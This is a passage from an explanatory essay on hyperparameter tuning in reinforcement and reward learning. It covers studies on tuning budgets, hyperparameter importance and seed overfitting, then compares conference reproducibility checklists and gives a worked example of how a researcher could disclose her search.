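| 9 | 62.8 | 63.1 |

Someone who already knew to avoid 2e-5 would expect as good a result from three trials as someone who didn't would expect from five. The curve therefore depends on the search range as well as the method, and two methods' curves are comparable only if their ranges are equally well chosen.

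Even with nine draws, the expected score is below the actual best of 63.5, because the formula assumes sampling with replacement, and nine such draws miss the best of nine runs 35% of the time. The estimate is therefore reliable only when n is much smaller than N. It also ignores noise in the validation scores, so it is too high if luck raised the top ones.

Dodge and colleagues used these curves to compare methods at every budget, and found published comparisons that would have come out differently with more or less computation. For a reward model, the vertical axis could be held-out accuracy, or the return of a relearned policy if the budget also counts the policy training.

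### Good scores arrive before stable rankings

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a comparison settles as the tuning budget grows. They trained 162,864 policies on recorded behaviour, using ten algorithms and 114 datasets, with about 200 trials for most algorithm-dataset pairs. Some algorithms imitate the recorded actions and others learn from recorded rewards, but none learns a reward function. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches the average return in the dataset.

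They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of algorithms that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ten algorithms make 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.6 means that the rankings agree on 36 pairs and disagree on nine.

On continuous-control tasks, such as controlling a robot's movements, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials. Agreement with the final ranking of algorithms improved more slowly, so a researcher could find excellent settings for every algorithm and still rank them incorrectly. This can happen when several algorithms have similar best scores, because a small late improvement can change their order.

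On Atari games, by contrast, the ranking largely settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. This comparison was probably easier, because it had only five algorithms and one of them, BCQ, scored far below the rest. BCQ's interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the scores) was 0.05, while the others' were between 0.84 and 0.99, so four of the ten pairs could be ranked almost immediately.

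Omi and colleagues call 25 to 50 trials a practical compromise. Their searches covered 5 to 12 hyperparameters, so a search over only the learning rate and number of epochs of a reward model may need fewer. The number of trials needed to get a good score is a poor guide to the number needed to compare methods.

They also compared published settings with tuned ones on 49 datasets, and tuning put the algorithm IQL ahead of BCQ. The choice of datasets can also change which algorithm wins. When they drew random sets of ten continuous-control datasets from their 57, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both of their summary scores about 25% of the time.

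Results varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of the 731 algorithm-dataset pairs. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of hyperparameters, because each trial was a single run and the variation between configurations includes variation from the seed. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. The ranking within that quarter may therefore be mostly chance, and more trials would do little to show which configuration is best.

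### Which hyperparameters matter most

For each dataset, Omi and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between each hyperparameter and the score, which measures how consistently the score rises or falls as the setting increases. They took the absolute value and divided it by the total over all of the algorithm's hyperparameters:

$$s_h = \frac{|\rho_h|}{\sum_j |\rho_j|}$$

On Atari, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm, with a median share of 56% for CQL. In continuous control, it mattered most for only some of them. The most important hyperparameter there was the discount factor for BCQ, the number of hidden units for Decision Transformer, and the strength of a penalty on the policy for ReBRAC. The most important hyperparameter also often differed between datasets.

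Usually one to three hyperparameters dominated. For VQ-BeT, an imitation method with 12 tuned hyperparameters, the top three on each dataset had a median share of 74.5%. This is well above the share of roughly half that the top three would have if none of the 12 had any effect, since chance would still make some correlations larger than others. Omi and colleagues instead compare it with 25%, the share that three out of 12 would have if all mattered equally, which exaggerates the concentration.

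The correlation can also miss an important hyperparameter. If three learning rates, from lowest to highest, score 60, 64 and 60, the correlation is zero because the score rises and then falls. Without the highest rate, the correlation is 1. The learning rate can therefore look unimportant because the researcher chose a good range, with the best value in the middle. This may partly explain why the learning rate ranks low in continuous control.

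Omi and colleagues checked whether failed runs at extreme values were affecting the results by trimming 10% and then 25% of the runs at the boundaries of the search ranges. The top-ranked hyperparameter stayed the same for every algorithm. This is good evidence that runs at the extremes don't determine which hyperparameter ranks first, but it doesn't show how the others rank or what would happen in a range centred elsewhere.

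They also checked whether their ranges were too narrow by counting trials with at least one hyperparameter within 5% of a boundary. The share of such trials was about the same among the best 10% of trials as among all trials, with a median difference of 0.1 percentage points. This test is weaker for algorithms with many hyperparameters, since most of their trials are near some boundary anyway. For CQL, the share rose from 78.5% of all trials to 83.3% of the best 10%. If its hyperparameters were independent, this rise could mean that one of them was near a boundary in 30% of the best trials instead of the expected 10%.

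CQL also ranked last in continuous control, and a best value near the edge of the search range matters most for a method that ranks poorly. Omi and colleagues tested another explanation for the low rank, a faulty implementation, by running the original CQL code, which performed about as well as their tuned version. Widening CQL's search ranges would be the natural next test.

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) used a different method, functional analysis of variance. It estimates the share of the variation in performance that each hyperparameter explains, so it can detect a peak in the middle of a range. Again, one or two hyperparameters dominated in each environment, and they differed between environments. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. The clipping range, which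 limits each policy update, mattered most on a simpler pendulum task.

These results are a reason not to tune only the learning rate out of habit in reward learning. Researchers could vary the settings of both learners together in a pilot and calculate the shares, but any share depends on how widely they varied each setting.

### Tuning seeds and test seeds

The best configuration found in a search usually scores well partly because of lucky seeds, so it tends to perform worse when the researcher reruns it on new ones. Eimer and colleagues measured how much worse it can perform. In one experiment, they tuned 11 hyperparameters of PPO on Acrobot, including the learning rate, which they sampled on a log scale from 1e-6 to 0.1. They compared random search with DEHB, which tries many configurations in short runs and gives longer runs to the promising ones. The scores in the table are costs, so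 lower is better.

| Tuning seeds per configuration | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 137 | 71 | 341 |
| 3 | 88 | 99 | 76 | 381 |
| 5 | 89 | 117 | 79 | 465 |
| 10 | 108 | 100 | 156 | 465 |

DEHB beats random search on the tuning seeds when one, three or five are used, but it does much worse on new seeds every time. Random search benefits from extra tuning seeds, though unevenly, and the gap between its performance on tuning seeds and new seeds disappears by ten tuning seeds. DEHB's gap stays large, possibly because it tries more configurations and so has more chances of finding a lucky one. But in that case averaging over more seeds should have helped, and it didn't.

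The same gap between tuning seeds and other seeds undermines the paper's comparison of search spaces. Eimer and colleagues gave each method a budget of ten full training runs and let it search one, three or all 11 hyperparameters. On the tuning seeds, DEHB's cost on Acrobot was 71 or 72 in every case. On other seeds, the cost of the configurations from the largest space rose to 341, so the similar tuning scores don't show that a larger search space does no harm.

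In a larger experiment, they tuned nine PPO settings for simulated robots with budgets of 16 and 64 runs, using five seeds for tuning and ten new ones for testing. With the larger budget, random search scored 6,344 on the Ant robot (higher is better), compared with 3,448 for the hand-tuned baseline. On the new seeds it scored only 669, so a paper that reported the tuning score would have presented a large loss as an improvement. DEHB dropped less, from 7,170 on the tuning seeds to 4,696 on the new ones. On HalfCheetah, random search fell from 7,891 to 950. Lucky seeds alone can't easily explain that drop, since the tuning score was already an average over five seeds. Some other difference between tuning and testing may have contributed.

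Eimer and colleagues recommend keeping tuning seeds and test seeds separate for every method in a comparison. If a researcher reports the new method's results on its tuning seeds and the baseline's results on fresh seeds, the new method gets an advantage unrelated to its quality.

### Benchmarks that allow only one configuration

A benchmark can favour methods that are insensitive to their hyperparameters by allowing each method only one configuration across all environments. In *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) run every configuration a few times in every environment and normalise the scores by rank, so a score of 0.25 means that a quarter of all the runs in that environment did worse. They then choose the configuration with the highest average normalised score and run it many more times.

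They tested this on four algorithms and six small environments, using 250 runs of every configuration to establish the correct ranking. They then simulated 10,000 papers with fewer runs. When the papers tuned separately for each environment with three runs per configuration, 47% ranked the algorithms wrongly on Acrobot. With 30 runs, 22% still did. When the papers used one configuration across all environments, three tuning runs were enough for every paper to get the overall ranking right.

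The first result concerns the ranking in one environment, while the second concerns an average over six, which is naturally steadier. The benchmark also doesn't show which algorithm is best for a particular task. It did show that one algorithm performed worse than random behaviour in two environments when it used the common configuration, a weakness that separate tuning had hidden.

When Patterson and colleagues chose configurations on two random environments and tested them on all six, the rankings were no longer stable and varied widely, even with 100 runs per configuration.

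*On the Consistency of Hyper-parameter Selection in Value-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score for how consistently the candidate values of an individual hyperparameter rank in the same order when the training conditions change. A reward-learning study could use the same idea to test whether the best learning rate stays the best when the base model or the source of the comparisons changes.

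### What changes when the reward is learned

These measures need a score for each configuration. The return under a learned reward is unsuitable because its scale changes with the configuration, so researchers have to choose an outside score, such as held-out accuracy or the true return after relearning. The choice of score may change the measured sensitivity and can even reverse which settings look best, as it did for McKinney and colleagues' running robot.

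The training also has two layers of luck, one in fitting the reward and one in training a policy on it. Let σ_r be the standard deviation between reward functions and σ_p the standard deviation between policies trained on the same one. If a researcher fits m reward functions and trains k policies on each, the variance of the average return is

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{mk}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between reward functions and also 10 points between policies trained on the same function. Training 50 policies on one reward function leaves a standard error of 10.1 points, because more policies don't average out the variation between reward functions. Training five policies on each of ten reward functions, as McKinney and colleagues did, reduces it to 3.5 points, and training one policy on each of 50 functions reduces it to 2.0. A proper test therefore has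 to refit the reward with new seeds as well as retrain the policy. Collecting new human comparisons would test another source of variation.

The first term in Adkins and colleagues' definition of sensitivity, performance when tuned for each task, assumes that the user can find the best configuration on every task, which requires knowing the true reward. A user who has to choose by a substitute, such as state divergence, will usually get lower performance, so the definition overstates what this user could gain by tuning. A study with an artificial true reward could report three averages: performance with each task's configuration chosen by the true reward, with each chosen by the substitute, and with the best common configuration. If the second average is no higher than the third, a user without the true reward might as well keep the common configuration.

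Nobody appears to have published Adkins and colleagues' measures for a learned reward, but the transfer results of Hussenot and colleagues give a rough upper limit on sensitivity. On five locomotion tasks, adversarial imitation averaged 1.08 with settings chosen on the same task and 0.59 with settings chosen on another. Each of the five chosen configurations was therefore scored once on its own task and four times on other tasks, for an overall average of about 0.69. The best common configuration must average at least that much, so the sensitivity is at most about 1.08 − 0.69 = 0.39. The same calculation gives at most 0.26 for PWIL and 0.14 for behavioural cloning. The true values could be much lower and in a different order, and they are on a different scale from the PPO results.

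## What a paper should report about its search

Readers can calculate those rough limits on sensitivity because Hussenot and colleagues published a score for every pair of tasks. Few papers disclose as much. Eimer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most reinforcement learning papers give only the final hyperparameters or a grid sweep, and that researchers rarely report which seeds they used for tuning and which for evaluation. With only the final values, a reader can rerun the chosen configuration but can't tell how many others the authors tried, or whether they tuned rival methods as thoroughly.

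### How the reporting rules developed

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2017) reported large performance differences between baselines, the established methods that researchers compare a new method with. Slides from the ICAI Summer School (2025) list this among several reproducibility problems in machine learning and include an example from recommender systems. Researchers could reproduce only 7 of 18 neural recommenders published between 2015 and 2018. Simple heuristics outperformed six of the seven, and the other did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. To judge whether a baseline was well tuned, readers need a description of its hyperparameter search as well as the new method's.

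Joelle Pineau, a co-author of the 2017 paper, then wrote a reproducibility checklist, which the machine learning conference NeurIPS used in 2019. Authors indicated whether they had reported the range of hyperparameters they considered, how they selected the best configuration, and the number of runs. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) adopted similar questions. Its 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* includes the bounds for each hyperparameter, the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the best configurations, and the method and criterion for choosing them.

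Both organisations have since become less specific about ranges. NeurIPS (2021) introduced a broader checklist. In the current 16-item version, NeurIPS asks whether authors specified the training details, including the hyperparameters and how they chose them, but doesn't ask for ranges or the number of trials. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for ACL's conferences, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS list and has no explicit question about bounds.

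AAAI, a general AI conference, still asks whether a paper gives the "number and range of values tried per (hyper-) parameter" and the criterion for selecting the final setting (AAAI, 2025). The wording is the same as in its *Reproducibility Checklist* for 2023. IJCAI, another general AI conference, includes the same question in its *Reproducibility* guidance but makes it a condition only for the higher of two passing grades, "convincing". A paper without the ranges can still count as "credible".

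| Checklist | Range of values | Number of trials | Selection | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2026 | No question | No question | How the authors chose the hyperparameters | Compute per run, estimated total, and whether the project used more than the paper reports |
| AAAI, 2026 | Range tried for each hyperparameter | Number of values tried for each hyperparameter | Criterion for the final setting | Hardware and software, but no total |
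| IJCAI, 2026 | Same as AAAI, for the higher grade | Same as AAAI, for the higher grade | Same as AAAI, for the higher grade | Infrastructure, if running time is critical |
| ACL Rolling Review, current | No explicit question | No explicit question | Method of model selection, and the dataset used for tuning | Total for all experiments, not just the final runs |
| ACL, 2021 | Bounds for each hyperparameter | Exact number of training and evaluation runs | Method and criterion | Infrastructure, and average runtime or energy |

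An author can truthfully answer yes to AAAI's question without reporting how many configurations were tried. With three learning rates and three training lengths, a full grid has nine configurations, while changing one setting at a time takes five.

The NeurIPS question about compute partly makes up for the lack of a question about trials. Suppose a paper reports 15 runs of two GPU-hours each and a project total of 600 GPU-hours. The other 570 hours are enough for 285 more runs, so a reader can tell that a lot of work went unreported, although some of it may not have been tuning.

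ACL Rolling Review is the strictest in one respect, because it asks authors to report the results of their tuning experiments, including manual ones that they stopped early or that did not lead to their best results. Authors who followed this fully would publish the scores of the losing configurations, which are more informative than a range. Authors should also name the dataset they used for tuning. For a reward model, this would show whether they chose the learning rate on the same benchmark they use to report its accuracy.

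None of the current checklists in the table covers the spacing of the values, whether the chosen value lies at an edge of the search range, or which settings came from earlier work. They also don't separate the reward learner from the policy learner. Authors could therefore describe their PPO search in detail and answer yes on the checklist without reporting how they chose the reward model's learning rate.

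### Whether authors comply

Answering "no" on a checklist usually carries no automatic penalty. NeurIPS rejects any submission that lacks the checklist, but authors may answer "no" if they explain why, for example because error bars would have required too much compute. ACL Rolling Review similarly rejects without review only submissions that systematically fail to give either a section reference or a justification. AAAI 2027 requires authors to upload the completed checklist, shows it to reviewers, and counts reproducibility towards the final decision. It also tells reviewers to disregard promises to release code and data after acceptance.

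There is little evidence on what authors report. Research Information's *Nine ways a paper tells you it won’t reproduce* (2026) cites an audit of 400 papers from two leading AI conferences, which found that none documented everything a reader would need to rebuild the work. The papers predate the current checklists, so we can't tell from the audit whether the checklists have helped. A paper that fully reported its hyperparameter search would also fail the audit's standard if it omitted anything else.

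*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 in which an LLM assistant checked 234 papers, volunteered by their authors, against the conference's checklist. Volunteers may be more careful than other authors, so this sample can't give a compliance rate for the whole conference. But a similar assistant could help find hyperparameter ranges, because it can search a long appendix faster than a reviewer can. Nobody appears to have counted how many papers on reward learning disclose their ranges.

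### Advice from reinforcement learning

Researchers need a sound search before they can report one. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a workflow that tunes first and compares afterwards:

1. Choose a set of values for each hyperparameter and run each configuration several times.
2. Check whether the best value is at the edge of the set. If it is, widen the set and repeat.
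3. Run the chosen configuration again, and add more runs if the results are too uncertain.

They recommend the same repeated runs and edge check when a program chooses the configurations. A paper that follows this workflow should describe every round of the search, because listing only the final range would hide the trials that led to it.

Patterson and colleagues also distinguish an algorithm whose hyperparameters have not been set from a "fully-specified algorithm", in which each one has a value. They compare the first to a species of rat and the second to a subspecies, such as the common lab rat. Researchers who test only one set of final values have studied one fully-specified algorithm, and need more evidence before they can make claims about the algorithm in general.

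A paper that gives training length in episodes should also give the number of environment steps, because episodes can vary widely in length. In an example from the same guide, one agent explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode, while another finds the goal in 100, so the first agent gets about 100 times as much experience from one episode.

Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning as many hyperparameters as possible over a broad search space, because most of those they tested had a large effect. The worst value of a hyperparameter performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. These results are for ordinary reinforcement learning, but they suggest that an untuned default can matter as much as a tuned setting, so authors should list their defaults as well.

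### What readers can learn from published disclosures

McKinney and colleagues published the final hyperparameter values for their running robot, but they gave no search ranges and omitted the reward model's learning rate and batch size. A reader could set up the policy training from the published values but would have to find the missing reward-model settings in the code or guess them. The paper's lists also don't show whether the reward model was tuned for one of the policy-training budgets being compared. If it was, the reward model's settings may have suited that budget better than the others.

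*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) lists every value tried for the learning rate, weight decay and warm-up (the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises to its full value). Readers can see how far apart the values are, work out how many configurations a full grid would contain, and check whether a chosen value lies at the edge of its range. But the lists don't show how close the other configurations came to the best one. Malik and colleagues published the benchmark score for every learning rate and number of epochs in their first sweep, so readers can look for patterns that the paper doesn't discuss.

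In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained reward models with 150 and 400 million parameters for chat, reasoning and safety. The main text refers to an appendix for the specifics of the hyperparameter sweep, but it names three of the swept settings: how many layers to freeze, whether to use DoRA (a fine-tuning method that restricts how the weights can change), and the rank, which controls how tight that restriction is. The best reasoning models used DoRA.

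From the main text alone, a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from DoRA. The runs with and without it may also have differed in learning rate, and Pan leaves testing the separate components to future work. A reader would need the scores of matched runs to find out, so a list of ranges wouldn't be enough. Pan also tried two other ways of turning these language models into reward models and found they performed worse. To judge that comparison, a reader would need to know how many configurations of each alternative Pan tried.

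*Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (Miller, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account. The study involves no learned reward, but the researchers also had to tune several methods fairly. They trained simulated robots with touch sensors to find an object, bounce a ball and rotate two balls in one hand. They compared plain PPO with versions that learn an additional task, such as predicting a representation of future sensor readings. For each combination of method and task, they ran a search with 20 trials. After five initial trials, the search program chose configurations partly from earlier results. The paper names the settings they searched and gives the details in an appendix.

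Their compute figures show how much of a project can go into tuning. Each search took about 50 hours and the final five runs about 10 hours, for a total of 1,260 hours across 21 combinations of experiment and task. Counting only the final runs would have given 210 hours, a sixth of the real figure. They probably used one seed per tuning trial, since a trial took 2.5 hours on average and a final run about two, unless they ran several seeds at the same time.

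Miller and colleagues gave every method 20 trials, but plain PPO had five settings to search and the prediction methods had eight. Having more settings makes a good configuration harder to find with the same number of trials. The new methods had this disadvantage, which makes their better results more convincing. If the five initial trials were random draws, they had a 95% chance of hitting a good region only if it filled at least about 45% of the search space. How well the other 15 trials did depends on what the first five found.

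The listed search did not include the number of past sensor readings in the robots' observations. The robots used 16 steps of history for the finding task and four for the other two. Miller and colleagues write that they found these lengths empirically, so they must have run some experiments before or alongside the 20 trials.

### A model disclosure

Suppose the invented researcher with 20,000 comparisons has finished her study. She ran her planned grid of 12 reward-model configurations and found that the highest learning rate, 1e-5, did best. She therefore added 3e-5, with both batch sizes and both training lengths. Then she trained language models with PPO on the scores of the chosen reward model. Her first table covers the settings she searched:

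| Learner | Setting | Values or bounds | Spacing | Chosen value | At an edge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Learning rate | 1e-6, 3e-6, 1e-5; then 3e-5 | Roughly threefold | 1e-5 | No, after the extension |
| Reward | Batch size | 64, 256 comparisons | Fourfold | 64 | Yes, lower |
| Reward | Training length | 1, 2 epochs | One epoch | 2 | Yes, upper |
| Policy | Learning rate | 1e-7 to 1e-5 | Log-uniform draws | 1.2e-6 | No |
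| Policy | KL penalty | 0.01 to 0.3 | Log-uniform draws | 0.05 | No |
| Policy | Training length | Up to 100,000 episodes | Checkpoint every 10,000 | 60,000 | No |

Her second table describes the two searches:

| Learner | Configurations | Tuning seeds | Selection criterion | Failed runs | Inherited settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 16: a grid of 12, then 4 more | 3 per configuration, 48 runs | Mean accuracy on 2,000 validation comparisons | 2 diverged, both at 3e-5; scored as 50% | AdamW with no weight decay, from the base model's published recipe |
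| Policy | 20 random draws, with 10 checkpoints each | 1 per configuration, 20 runs | How often raters preferred its responses to the starting model's on 200 validation prompts | 3 collapsed into repeated text; scored as losing every comparison | Batch of 512 episodes and clipping range of 0.2, from public code |

In the first table, the best number of epochs and the best batch size are still at the edges of their search ranges. When a researcher tries only two values, the better one is always at an edge, so she has to try a third or report that the best value is at the edge, as she does here. A third epoch or a batch size of 32 might have done better.

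The second table includes the policy's checkpoints because they raise the number of candidates from 20 to 200.

She counts failed runs instead of dropping them, and scores a diverged reward model at 50%, the accuracy of guessing. If two of a configuration's three runs diverged and she dropped both, the configuration would get the score of its one success. Patterson and colleagues advise caution about removing outliers in reinforcement learning, where researchers rarely have independent grounds for excluding a run. Miller and colleagues plotted their results on the ball-rotation task twice, once with all the seeds and once with only those that had learned at least one rotation.

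A few facts fit better in a paragraph below the tables. She put all comparisons about any given prompt in the same data set. After tuning, she refitted the reward model with five new seeds, trained a new policy on each refitted model, and had raters judge the policies on prompts she had not used before. Tuning took 576 GPU-hours and the final runs took 130. She also releases a file that lists each run's settings, seed and score on one line. Readers can use it to answer questions she didn't ask, such as what result to expect from only five trials.

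In adversarial imitation learning, the discriminator would replace the reward model in both tables. Authors who used the benchmark's true reward to choose settings should say so under the selection criterion.

### The same result, claimed twice

Suppose the eight reward-model configurations with a learning rate of 3e-6 or 1e-5 had a mean validation accuracy between 70% and 72%. At 1e-6, accuracy was between 65% and 68%, and at 3e-5, two of the 12 runs diverged. The researcher might be tempted to write:

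> Our reward model is robust to the choice of hyperparameters.

Her results support a narrower claim:

> With 20,000 comparisons and learning rates of 3e-6 and 1e-5, mean validation accuracy over three seeds was between 70% and 72% for batch sizes of 64 and 256 and for one and two epochs. Accuracy was lower at 1e-6, and two of the 12 runs at 3e-5 diverged. We did not test how these settings affect the trained policy.

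The first version covers hyperparameters she never varied, such as the weight decay, and learning rates at which she saw the method do badly. It also doesn't specify what stayed the same. A reader who plans to use the reward model for PPO would probably conclude that the policy's quality is robust, but she trained policies on only one reward-model configuration.

Where the longer version won't fit, such as in an abstract, she could write that accuracy varied by two points between learning rates of 3e-6 and 1e-5. She would be leaving out the batch sizes and epochs, but she wouldn't be claiming anything she hasn't tested.

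### Objections about cost, effort and secrecy

Sweeping a very large model may be too expensive, but a paper can easily report that no sweep was run. A sentence such as "We ran one configuration and took its learning rate from earlier work" is enough. Results from a single configuration can support a claim that the method works, but not that it is insensitive to its hyperparameters.

Developers can also tune smaller models and transfer the settings to larger ones. Stiennon and colleagues partly did this when they extrapolated their policies' learning rates from model size. Greg Yang and colleagues proposed a more systematic method, μTransfer, in 2022. It rescales a network's initial parameters and learning rates so that the best learning rate stays roughly the same as the network gets wider.

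Their main results came from training networks from scratch. A reward model usually starts from a trained language model and trains for a much shorter time, so the transfer needs checking. Authors who tune this way should report the size of the small model, the rule they used to scale its settings, and any runs that tested those settings at full size. If a full sweep would take too much compute, three full-size runs could show whether the best learning rate has moved far, using a third of the transferred rate, the transferred rate itself, and three times it.

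Faster software can also shorten a search. In *NASimJax*, Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026) built a simulator in which agents learn to find weaknesses in computer networks. It runs up to 80 times as fast as the most widely used earlier simulator, which they say makes large hyperparameter sweeps feasible. The overall speedup depends on the simulator's share of the training time. Making the simulator 80 times as fast makes the whole run about nine times as fast if simulation took 90% of the time, but only about 1.1 times as fast if it took 10%. Fitting a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons involves no simulator, so a faster one wouldn't help there.

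Informal tuning is harder to report because a researcher may try a learning rate, watch the loss for ten minutes, then stop the run and try another without writing anything down. The script that launches the runs can save the settings, seed and outcome of each one, including those stopped early. If nobody kept a log, an estimate such as "about 30 short runs by hand" is still useful. ACL Rolling Review likewise prefers an estimate of compute to no figure.

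A log can't show what the researcher learned from earlier projects. Choi and colleagues, for example, could not have captured in a table what informed their first guesses at search ranges. A paper can partly make up for this by naming the source of any inherited settings, so that readers at least know where the search started.

Many readers skip appendices, so a paper should report the tested range next to the claim that depends on it. The full tables should go in the appendix, where people who want to reproduce or extend the work will look for them. NeurIPS wants the important training details in the main paper but lets authors explain elsewhere how they selected hyperparameters, and AAAI accepts information in a technical appendix if the main paper refers to it explicitly.

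Companies have a stronger reason to say little, because exact settings could help competitors. NeurIPS accepts "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer about code. But a company can describe its search without giving the values. It could write that it tried 12 learning rates, from a tenth to ten times the chosen rate, and that accuracy stayed within two points of the best over a threefold range. Ouyang and colleagues also used relative terms when they discussed changes of up to 50% in the learning rate, although they published the rate itself.

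A relative range lets readers judge how far a sensitivity claim extends, but they can't repeat the runs, so they still have to trust the company's account. Patterson and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, which show what a system can do, from scientific studies, which test hypotheses about how algorithms behave. A company that keeps its whole search secret can still demonstrate that its model performs well, but it gives outsiders no good reason to believe that the method is easy to tune or would beat a rival tuned with equal care.
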